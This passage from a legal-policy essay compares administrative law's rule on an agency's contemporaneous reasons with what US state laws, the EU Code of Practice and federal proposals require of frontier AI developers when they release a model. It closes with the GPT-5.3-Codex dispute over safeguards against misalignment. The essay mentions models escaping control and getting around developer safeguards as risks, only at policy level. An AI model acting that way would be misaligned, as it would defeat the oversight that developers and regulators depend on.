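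To find out whether a stated reason was the real one, a reviewer has to ask whether the decision would have been different if the reason had turned out to be wrong. Most of the useful evidence lies outside the explanation, including what the decision makers did before committing, how they treated others to whom the same reason applied, and what they did when part of the reason no longer held. None of this is conclusive, because people can have several reasons, each strong enough on its own.

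Suppose the executives of the company in the earlier example decided to release their model because a rival had just released one. They then had a language model write a justification from the test results, which was that their model gave a novice intruder no real help. The tests may have been sound and the statement true, but it was still a pretext if the executives would have released the model whatever the novices had managed to do. A note from before the tests listing which results would stop the release would be good evidence that the results mattered. If the executives had instead set the release date and then prompted the language model for reasons why the release was safe, that would suggest the results did not affect their decision.

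## What follows when the stated reasons fail

A court that finds an agency's stated reasons inadequate must still decide whether to cancel the agency's decision or leave it in place while the agency tries again. By then a regulation may govern a whole industry, and cancelling it could do more harm. The same choice would arise for an AI model. If the company in the earlier example were found to have tested its model badly, someone would still have to decide whether customers should lose access while the company repeated the tests.

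### What a court can do

In the mildest outcome, the court excuses the mistake as a *harmless error*, meaning one that made no difference, and lets the decision stand. The APA requires courts to take "due account" of this possibility. Courts are most willing to excuse an error when the agency made many findings and only a minor one was wrong.

A court may instead ask the agency for a fuller explanation before deciding the case. *Camp* allows this when an agency has explained a decision about a particular applicant too briefly for a court to review. Courts sometimes do much the same when an agency has left a narrow question unanswered. *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (Walker and Saywell, 2021) describes an asylum case, *Ucelo-Gomez v. Mukasey*, in which the Second Circuit needed to know whether wealthy Guatemalans counted as a "particular social group" that asylum law protects.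 In 2006 the court put the question to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, but kept control of the case. The Board promptly answered no, and in 2007 the court accepted the answer and ruled against the applicants.

The next step up is to return the decision to the agency but leave it in force. Lawyers call this "remand without vacatur" (*vacatur* is the cancellation of a decision). Under the usual test, from the D.C. Circuit's *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the court considers how serious the defect is, including how likely the agency is to find an adequate justification, and how much disruption would result from cancelling a decision that the agency may soon reinstate. In *Allied-Signal*, the Commission had charged its licensees annual fees without properly explaining why it refused relief to a uranium processor that could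 not pass the cost on to customers. The judges thought the Commission might be able to explain the refusal, and cancelling the fees would have required it to refund money that it might never have recovered.

An agency whose regulation stays in force has little reason to hurry. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit found that the EPA had not adequately explained its emission limits for medical waste incinerators. The Sierra Club thought the limits were too weak but asked the court to keep them, because weak limits were better than none. The court left them in place, and the EPA took until 2009 to finish its response.

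The most severe outcome is remand with vacatur, which cancels the decision and makes the agency start again if it still wants the same result. This is the ordinary remedy, since the APA requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. The D.C. Circuit used it in *Tabor*, where the actuaries' board had published no reasons. Courts are more likely to choose it when the defect is central to the decision or when cancellation would cause little disruption. According to Notice & Comment, the government has begun to argue that the APA does not itself authorize courts to cancel regulations.

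### The charge of waste

Even vacatur does not stop an agency from reaching the same result again, as the SEC did after the first Chenery ruling. Critics therefore say that many remands waste everyone's time, because the agency will just repeat its decision with better reasons.

An agency can make the same decision again after a court faults its reasons. The Postal Regulatory Commission sets a pricing formula for package delivery and other services in which the Postal Service competes with private companies. United Parcel Service challenged the formula, and the D.C. Circuit found flaws in the Commission's reasoning. The Commission revised its analysis and adopted the same formula. The company sued again and lost. Notice & Comment wrote that "nothing changed" after at least two trips to the court.

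The delay can be much worse for an individual. In *Negusie v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court told the immigration authorities to decide whether someone forced to take part in persecution could still receive asylum. The applicant had been forced to work as a prison guard in Eritrea. Walker and Saywell report that his case spent more than eleven years with the authorities before it returned to a federal appeals court.

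Neither case shows how often remand is pointless. That depends on what agencies usually do when a court sends a decision back, which few people have studied.

### What agencies do after remand

In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) tested an assumption held by most administrative lawyers, that a court's ruling changes what the agency does in the case. They studied cases from the 1980s and found that agencies made major changes after 40 per cent of remands. The Notice & Comment writer who reported the figure had expected it to be lower.

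Whether 40 per cent is a lot depends on what one thinks remand is for. Most challengers who won in court did not get a major change from the agency, but a judge who assumed that the agency would repeat its decision would have been badly wrong in two cases out of five. The figure also does not show that the court rulings caused the changes, because an agency may change course after a remand for unrelated reasons, such as new leadership.

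The newer study, by Walker and Saywell, covers only immigration cases. They started with 239 cases that federal appeals courts had sent back to the agency, and requested its later decisions under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents arrived over more than a year and were so heavily redacted that research assistants had to match them to the court rulings by comparing dates and facts, which they managed for 213 cases.

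In 108 of these cases (50.7 per cent), the immigrant won at least some of the relief first sought. In 44 (20.7 per cent), the immigrant lost outright, nine of them after failing to appear. The other 61 were hard to classify, including 34 that the authorities closed or shelved, sometimes because the government had decided not to pursue the person and in at least four cases because the person had died. The average case took 2.2 years after the remand, and half took 1.6 years or less.

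Some judges had been reluctant to send cases back because they feared the immigrant would only lose again. These results suggest that their fear was exaggerated, but not that better reasoning changes the outcome half the time. The courts had sent some of these cases back because of legal errors or unanswered questions, not poor explanations. A person's circumstances can also change enough in two years to create a new right to stay. And 92 per cent of these immigrants had lawyers, a far higher share than earlier studies had found among immigrants generally. The study also had no comparison group of similar cases that the courts had not sent back.

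Ridgway and Ames found much less effect in veterans' cases, where constant remands did not change the share of successful claims. The two findings are compatible because Ridgway and Ames studied an agency's overall results, while Walker and Saywell followed individual cases that a court had sent back. An immigrant can win on remand without the agency changing how it treats later applicants.

Walker and Saywell think remands do affect those other applicants. Courts review fewer than 2 per cent of immigration decisions, so correcting one result at a time would achieve little. If a court makes the agency correct its own reasoning, the correction may spread to other cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals discussed the court's reasoning in nearly 80 per cent of its decisions on remand. In a separate study, Walker and Matthew Wiener interviewed senior officials at a dozen agency appeal bodies,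 and many described using court rulings in training and guidance. It is plausible that corrections spread this way, but the evidence is mostly the officials' own account of how well they follow court rulings.

The evidence is thin, but it doesn't support a general assumption that agencies will reach the same decision after a remand. Anyone who wants to skip a remand as useless needs a reason specific to that case.

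### *Calcutt* and harmless error

In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the Supreme Court reviewed a ruling by lower-court judges who thought they had such a reason. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises banks, had fined Harry Calcutt, the former chief executive of a Michigan bank, $125,000 and barred him from the industry. His bank had lent heavily to a group of 19 family businesses, which stopped paying in 2009 while owing $38 million. The FDIC's board found that he had mishandled the loans and concealed the problem.

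To punish Calcutt, the board had to find that his misconduct had harmed the bank or benefited him. It identified three harms to the bank: $30,000 written off on one loan, $6.4 million in losses on others, and the cost of investigators, auditors and lawyers. The Sixth Circuit held that the board had used too loose a test of causation. Under the correct test, he was responsible for the $30,000, for only part of the $6.4 million, and for none of the investigation costs. Two of the three judges upheld both penalties anyway, because they thought that the evidence supported the penalties and that another agency proceeding would be "an idle and useless formality".

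The Supreme Court reversed, and even the government's lawyers agreed that the case should have gone back to the FDIC. The agency had discretion over whether to punish Calcutt and how severely, and it had never considered whether the smaller set of harms deserved the same penalties. The justices said that a court need not send a case back to an agency if there is not "the slightest uncertainty" about the outcome, but that they had applied this exception only narrowly, such as when the law required the agency to reach the result it did. The Sixth Circuit then cancelled the order and returned the case to the agency in *Harry Calcutt, III v. FDIC*.

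Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, criticized the decision the next day in *Chenery in the Trenches*, published on Notice & Comment. He wrote that every federal appeals court already upheld some defective decisions when it was confident that the agency would make the same decision again. Judges did this to avoid obvious waste, most often in immigration and disability cases, and the APA's instruction about harmless error, which the Supreme Court had not mentioned, supported the practice. Bagley accepted that strict remands might improve agency decisions over time, but said they also made agencies slower and more expensive to run, and that courts should at least try to weigh these effects against each other.

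He also conceded that Calcutt's case might have been a bad one for leniency, and it was. A regulator that learns a banker caused much less loss than it had thought could reasonably impose a smaller fine. The Sixth Circuit showed that the evidence could support the original penalties, but not that the FDIC would still have chosen them.

### *White Lion* and the unread marketing plans

Two years later, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court admitted that *Calcutt* had left a problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told manufacturers seeking permission to sell flavoured e-cigarette products that their marketing plans, which described how they would limit sales and advertising to discourage new users, would be "critical" to their applications. It then rejected the applications without evaluating the plans, "for the sake of efficiency".

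By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the FDA no longer disputed that this was an error. It argued that the error was harmless, because it had since read very similar plans from other manufacturers and rejected those applications too. The Fifth Circuit had refused to consider this. It read *Calcutt* to mean that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the same decision regardless.

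All nine justices thought that reading was too strict. Courts had long accepted, for example, that a remand is pointless when an agency has plenty of sound findings and one bad one. But the justices were also wary of the FDA's position. If a court could uphold a flawed decision whenever it thought the agency would have reached the same result, harmless error "might swallow the remand rule". They quoted Friendly's view that a court should generally send a decision back despite a possibility, "even a strong one", that the agency will reach the same result by different reasoning. They left the "vexing problem" unsolved and told the Fifth Circuit to consider the question again.

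The contemporaneous-reasons rule lets a court uphold a decision when nine of an agency's ten findings survive review, because the court is still relying on the agency's own reasons. But if the agency's only reason fails and the court upholds the decision because it predicts the agency would find another, the court is relying on a reason nobody gave, which is what Frankfurter objected to in 1943.

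The FDA's case falls somewhere between the two. The agency refused permission mainly because the manufacturers had no rigorous evidence that the benefit of their sweet flavours over tobacco flavour outweighed the risk to young people, and the Supreme Court rejected the main objections to that reasoning. The FDA's original decisions also said that, in its experience, marketing restrictions could not make up for an otherwise inadequate application. Its later refusals fit that view, and they are better evidence than a lawyer's prediction because the FDA made them in real cases after reading the marketing plans. But it had already rejected a great many applications without reading the plans, so it would have been embarrassed to find that they mattered.

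In *A Small Step to a Better APA*, on Notice & Comment, Bagley thought the FDA should win this argument, and on these facts he is probably right. He was also puzzled that the justices discussed errors about "the governing law", since no statute required the FDA to evaluate the plans and its mistake was breaking its own assurance that it would. That assurance is the best argument for a remand. Manufacturers prepared the plans because the FDA told them to, so a court might want the agency to read them even if the court expects the same decision.

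### The cost of explaining everything in advance

Remands are easy to see, but Shapiro and Murphy argue that agencies bear a larger burden before anyone sues. In 1971 the EPA proposed its first national air quality standards on January 30 and published the final version three months later. The following year the federal workplace safety agency regulated asbestos in six months. Important regulations now often take many years.

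Shapiro and Murphy mostly blame the courts. In 1967 the Supreme Court made it much easier for companies to challenge a regulation before the agency enforced it. Without the facts of an enforcement case, judges relied more on the agency's documents. They began to require agencies to publish the technical data behind a proposal and to answer every significant comment. They also closed the record once the agency adopted the regulation, so it generally could not add a helpful study later. The contemporaneous-reasons rule strengthened these demands, because an agency that failed to answer a comment during the rulemaking could not answer it in court.

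Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, give a recent example from the SEC. In 2021 the agency proposed that companies disclose more about purchases of their own shares, so that investors could judge the purposes and effects. The proposal had 102 pages, including 81 of justification. The SEC's economists added a 12-page memorandum, the agency considered 183 distinct comments, and its commissioners and staff held 20 meetings with members of the public. The final version in 2023 had 30 pages of new rules and forms and 179 pages explaining them. The Fifth Circuit found all this inadequate in a 26-page opinion. It held that the SEC had not properly responded to comments or analysed costs and benefits, and had not shown that improperly motivated share purchases were "a genuine problem".

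Phillips and Moffa think the SEC could have answered these criticisms fairly easily from its internal documents. They argue that agencies don't spend thousands of hours on a regulation without considering whether the problem exists. But long hours don't prove that the staff had a good answer. The Fifth Circuit first gave the SEC 30 days to correct the defects, which was too short for a new economic analysis but should have been enough to find an existing one. The SEC asked for more time, but the court refused and cancelled the rule in December 2023.

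Agencies lose in court often enough to worry about it. Phillips and Moffa cite a study of cases about the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board from 1996 to 2006, in which appeals judges voted against the agency about 36 per cent of the time when challengers called its decision arbitrary. In Moffa's own sample of EPA rules challenged in court between 1972 and 2022, about 45 per cent failed. These rates exclude regulations that never reached a court judgment. Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, examined all 90 of the EPA's regulations on toxic air emissions and found that courts had reviewed only 8 per cent.

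An agency can't be sure in advance which regulations will end up in court, so it may write long, defensive explanations for all of them. Moffa found that regulations with longer explanations were not significantly more likely to survive in court. Agencies may write most about the regulations they expect companies to challenge, which could hide some benefit of length, but the result still gives little reason to think 179 pages are safer than 80.

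### Letting the agency explain later

Shapiro and Murphy propose accepting later reasons drawn from evidence that was already public. They expect agencies would then write shorter explanations, and companies would have less incentive to sue over a minor point the agency had missed.

Shapiro and Murphy also argue that courts already accept later reasons in practice. In a remand without vacatur, the regulation stays in force while the agency writes the justification it should have had at the start. If a court will tolerate that for years, they say, it makes little sense to refuse to hear the same justification during the lawsuit.

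The comparison leaves out what the agency can do on remand. Its leaders have to reconsider the question and, knowing that their reason was bad, may change their minds. Shapiro and Murphy themselves describe this as the theory behind the Chenery rule. A lawyer defending a regulation in court looks only for a way to keep it. If the justices in *State Farm* had accepted the lawyers' arguments against airbags, the department might never have reconsidered and adopted a new requirement. Schuck and Elliott's 40 per cent suggests that such reversals are common enough to matter, and a court that accepted the lawyers' reasons would prevent many of them.

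Shapiro and Murphy could answer that workers go without protection while an agency reconsiders a cancelled safety regulation. That is a good argument for remand without vacatur, which makes the agency reconsider but keeps the regulation in force in the meantime, and a weaker one for letting lawyers finish the agency's reasoning.

Scholars also disagree about incentives. Walker and Saywell argue that an agency will take less care if it knows it will never have to redo its work. Bagley replies that officials have many other reasons to do a job properly, and would be foolish to count on a lawyer to rescue them years later. But he was defending a somewhat more forgiving approach to harmless error, which officials could not rely on in advance as they could on Shapiro and Murphy's rule. That rule is meant to let agencies leave more unsaid, and it would be hard to ensure that they left out only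 trivial points.

Phillips and Moffa's more limited proposal would let an agency publish only the short statement the APA requires. If sued, the agency could use internal memoranda, emails and even sworn statements to prove what its reasons had been at the time. The reasons would still have to date from the time of the decision, but the agency would no longer be expected to publish all of them. The D.C. Circuit allowed something similar in *Olivares*, but this proposal would apply to regulations that may affect millions of people.

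If an agency could defend a decision with internal emails, the public could not respond to reasoning it had never seen. The agency would also choose which emails to produce, and a sworn statement written for the lawsuit would raise the usual doubts about reasons given after the fact. A court could reduce these problems by accepting only documents from before the decision and requiring the agency to hand over the unhelpful ones too. Some agencies might then prefer to write the longer explanation, since their own files can defeat their case, as the Commerce Department's files from the time did in the dispute over the census question.

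## What AI developers must state when they release a model

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish brief reasons for a regulation, but American laws on frontier AI don't require anything comparable when a company releases a model. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summarize their risk assessments. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers must also explain to a regulator why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Neither the state laws nor the code prevents a developer from later defending a release on other grounds.

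### California's SB 53

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise, but they must disclose evidence that public bodies can check and legislators can use when they write later laws.

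SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of its system card. In the report, the company must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and list any other steps it took to follow its framework.

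A company can do all this without saying why it released the model. The company in the earlier example could report that novices got no real help from its model. It would not have to say that the release depended on this result, or why it thought the remaining risk was worth taking. A reader can sometimes work out part of the reason from the framework, for example if it rules out releasing any model above a certain threshold and the report puts the model below it. But this works only if the framework is precise, and according to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

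SB 53 might not require the company to report the novice test. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A novice who directs a model's attack on one company's network probably falls outside this definition. The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find in a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. The company later argued that equally capable models were free to download, but this exclusion would not apply because those are foundation models too.

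SB 53 does require a justification in two cases. A developer that redacts a published document must explain why, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the second requirement, a company could relax a threshold on March 1, release a model on March 2, and publish the new threshold and its justification on March 31. SB 53 does not specify which version the company must follow in the meantime. The public would see the reason for the change only after the release, much as the actuaries in *Tabor* saw the board's reasons only after its regulations were in place.

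The framework and transparency report are public, apart from redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model for its own staff does not have to publish a transparency report. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

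The law has almost no rules on revising a transparency report. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but a developer that edits an old one does not have to mark the changes or keep the earlier version online. It must keep redacted information for five years, but this requirement does not cover unredacted sentences that it later replaces. Outsiders who want to know what the developer said on release day may have to rely on a saved copy.

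The only limit on later defences is a ban on false or misleading statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it followed its framework. The ban applies to a defence offered months later as well as to the original report. It could cover some pretexts, such as a claim that tests had decided a release that executives had already chosen. But SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which could protect people who sincerely misremember their reasons. A company may also defend a release with a true argument that nobody considered beforehand, provided it does not claim to have considered it then.

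Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and only against large developers. Critics have already accused at least one developer of breaching the law. If the Attorney General wins such a case, the statutory penalty is a fine, and the law has no equivalent of a remand that would make the company reconsider the release.

SB 53 provides for examining a company's motives for punishing a whistleblower, but not its motives for releasing a model, even one the whistleblower had warned about. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This resembles the test Judge Lin applied to the government's treatment of Anthropic.

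### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version repeats much of California's SB 53 word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which passed the state's House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate the same models there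 and across the country (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The three laws differ in their dates, deadlines and fines:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Main state body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
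| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Like California, both states require developers to provide assessments and results at release, but not their reasons for releasing. They have the same ban on misleading statements and 30-day deadline for justifying a changed framework. They allow similar redactions and do not require a developer to preserve the original version of its transparency report.

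New York requires slightly more than California in the framework, because a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each required topic rather than only describe its approach. More important, New York's new office can make regulations, and the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. That wording seems broad enough for the office to require developers to state their reasons for a release, or to keep dated versions of their reports, without new legislation.

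The RAISE Act also says that nothing in it prevents a large developer from arguing that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, so after the break-in, the company in the example could blame the novice. This provision protects an argument about who caused the damage, not about whether the company had good reasons to release the model. Still, the legislature considered what developers might argue after an incident, and it protected one such argument without restricting any.

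Illinois adds an annual audit by an outside firm. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, with "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". Those requirements include following the framework, so if a company released a model that it should have held back under its framework, the auditor would have to write down why.

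This is the closest that any of the three state laws comes to requiring a reason for a release. But the auditor looks for a rationale only when the company has broken the rules, and may do so nearly a year afterward. The law does not specify whether the rationale has to be the one the company had at the time. An auditor who only interviewed the executives could record a post hoc rationalization and give it some authority. The auditor could reduce this risk by asking for documents from before the release, which the right of access is wide enough to allow.

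Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state agency also get a redacted copy, so the auditor may know more about the company's reasons than the officials who enforce the law. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

Illinois's duty to publish a transparency report has no delayed start, so it appears to apply from January 2027. A large developer would then have to summarize assessments made under its framework a year before Illinois requires it to have one. The gap should matter little, because California already requires a framework and New York will from January 2027.

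### The EU model report

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Since August 2025 these developers have had to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

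The Safety and Security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), not the Act itself, requires a written argument for releasing a model. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

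A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how it made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it.

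The company in the example would have to explain how the novice test supported its decision to release the model. The conditions under which that justification would fail may be even more useful. The company might write that its reasoning would no longer hold if users could connect the model to better hacking software. After the break-in, the AI Office could check whether that had happened. Because the company stated this condition before anyone knew how the release would turn out, it could not easily claim later that the software was irrelevant to its decision, and a reviewer would have less room to condemn it with hindsight.

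The Code allows more delay for the supporting evidence than for the reasons. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it immediately provides an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The Code is stricter here than the state laws, which never require those reasons and allow 30 days to justify a change to the framework.

The reasons are mostly confidential, however. The AI Office normally receives the unredacted report, but the public gets only a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive information. The summary is published only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed a post. A confidential report can still encourage care and give the regulator reliable evidence of how the company decided, but it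 does little for political accountability.

The Code allows revisions and sometimes requires them. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. Each update needs a version number, a date and a record of what changed and why. The company must also keep its documentation for at least ten years after putting the model on the market. A regulator could therefore judge the original release on the first version and the model's current availability on the latest one. In California, it might be impossible to judge the two separately if a company has edited its system card.

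The Code makes changes between versions easy to see, but it does not forbid a company from defending its first decision with an argument from a later version. The Commission can fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it would have to state its reasons under Article 296, and the Court of Justice could hold it to them. A developer challenging the order would face no equivalent limit on its defence of the release.

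### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a scheme under which developers can let the government examine certain models early. The scheme covers models that the head of the National Security Agency designates for their advanced cyber capabilities, using a classified testing process. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", who also get early access.

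The government gets access to the model, but the order does not require the developer to argue that the release is acceptable. Confidentiality terms cover the access, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer might consider a favourable government test its best reason for a release and still be unable to publish it. The order has no rules about revising explanations or later defences. By its terms, it does not authorize mandatory licensing or create rights enforceable in court.

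An official said in August that the scheme was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described this commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. By early December the administration had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

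### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills would replace some of this voluntary system with law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by December 4, 2026. Congress has been slow with AI legislation in general. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

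Two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original bill would have required model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards. Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues call her version the least prescriptive of the three.

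Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Maloy said companies should "be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That could mean showing test results, as in California, or defending the decision to release, as under the EU Code. The announcement does not propose to limit the arguments a developer may use later.

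Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change the current rules most, because it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the present scheme is less voluntary than Executive Order 14409 makes it sound. If officials are informally deciding which models are released, they may not be publishing decisions that a court could review.

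A licensing law would probably produce decisions covered by the contemporaneous-reasons rule. If the regulator refused a licence, the developer could ordinarily sue, and the rule would apply to the regulator. If the regulator approved a model and someone challenged the approval in court, the regulator's lawyers could not argue that similar models were free to download if it had not given that reason at the time. The developer could still use that argument in its own defence.

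## Releases whose justifications were disputed

Developers often explain a release even when no law requires them to, and critics check the explanation against the developer's own safety framework. In five cases between April 2025 and September 2026, a release or series of releases led to a public dispute or an admission of error. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, made allegations in four of these cases. OpenAI denies the allegations against it.

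Critics who call a release unjustified may mean that the company broke its framework, or that it took too great a risk. To decide whether the company broke its framework, a reviewer has to work out what the framework means, regardless of which reading the company had in mind, much as American courts now find the best meaning of a statute for themselves. To decide whether the company took too great a risk, she has to look at its tests and what it concluded from them, so the reasons it acted on matter. The two answers can differ, because a company can break a badly designed limit by releasing a harmless model, or release a dangerous model while keeping to a lax limit.

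### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is High if, for example, it can automate a whole cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But the model was the first to pass all the company's warning thresholds, so OpenAI could not rule out this ability and chose the higher rating as a precaution.

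A table in the framework sets out what a High rating requires. For cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protection against *misalignment*, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, whenever OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. That column makes no exceptions. The risks listed in the next column include a model that could get around OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

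OpenAI wrote in a system card note that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. It promised clearer wording in future versions of the framework.

Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and said it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety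 Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that reviews risks before a release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The text supports their reading better than OpenAI's, although OpenAI can argue that a safeguard is presumably meant for the risk listed beside it. An appendix to the framework lists the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, as shown by tests of long-range autonomy. OpenAI would hardly ever need that claim if a model without such autonomy required no misalignment safeguards, so lack of autonomy looks like a way to meet the requirement rather than an exemption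 from it.

On either reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also conceded that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report that the framework describes.

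The evidence OpenAI did have was mixed. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI supported OpenAI's conclusion. The model completed none of the multi-stage attacks it was given, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that it could not keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next or adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

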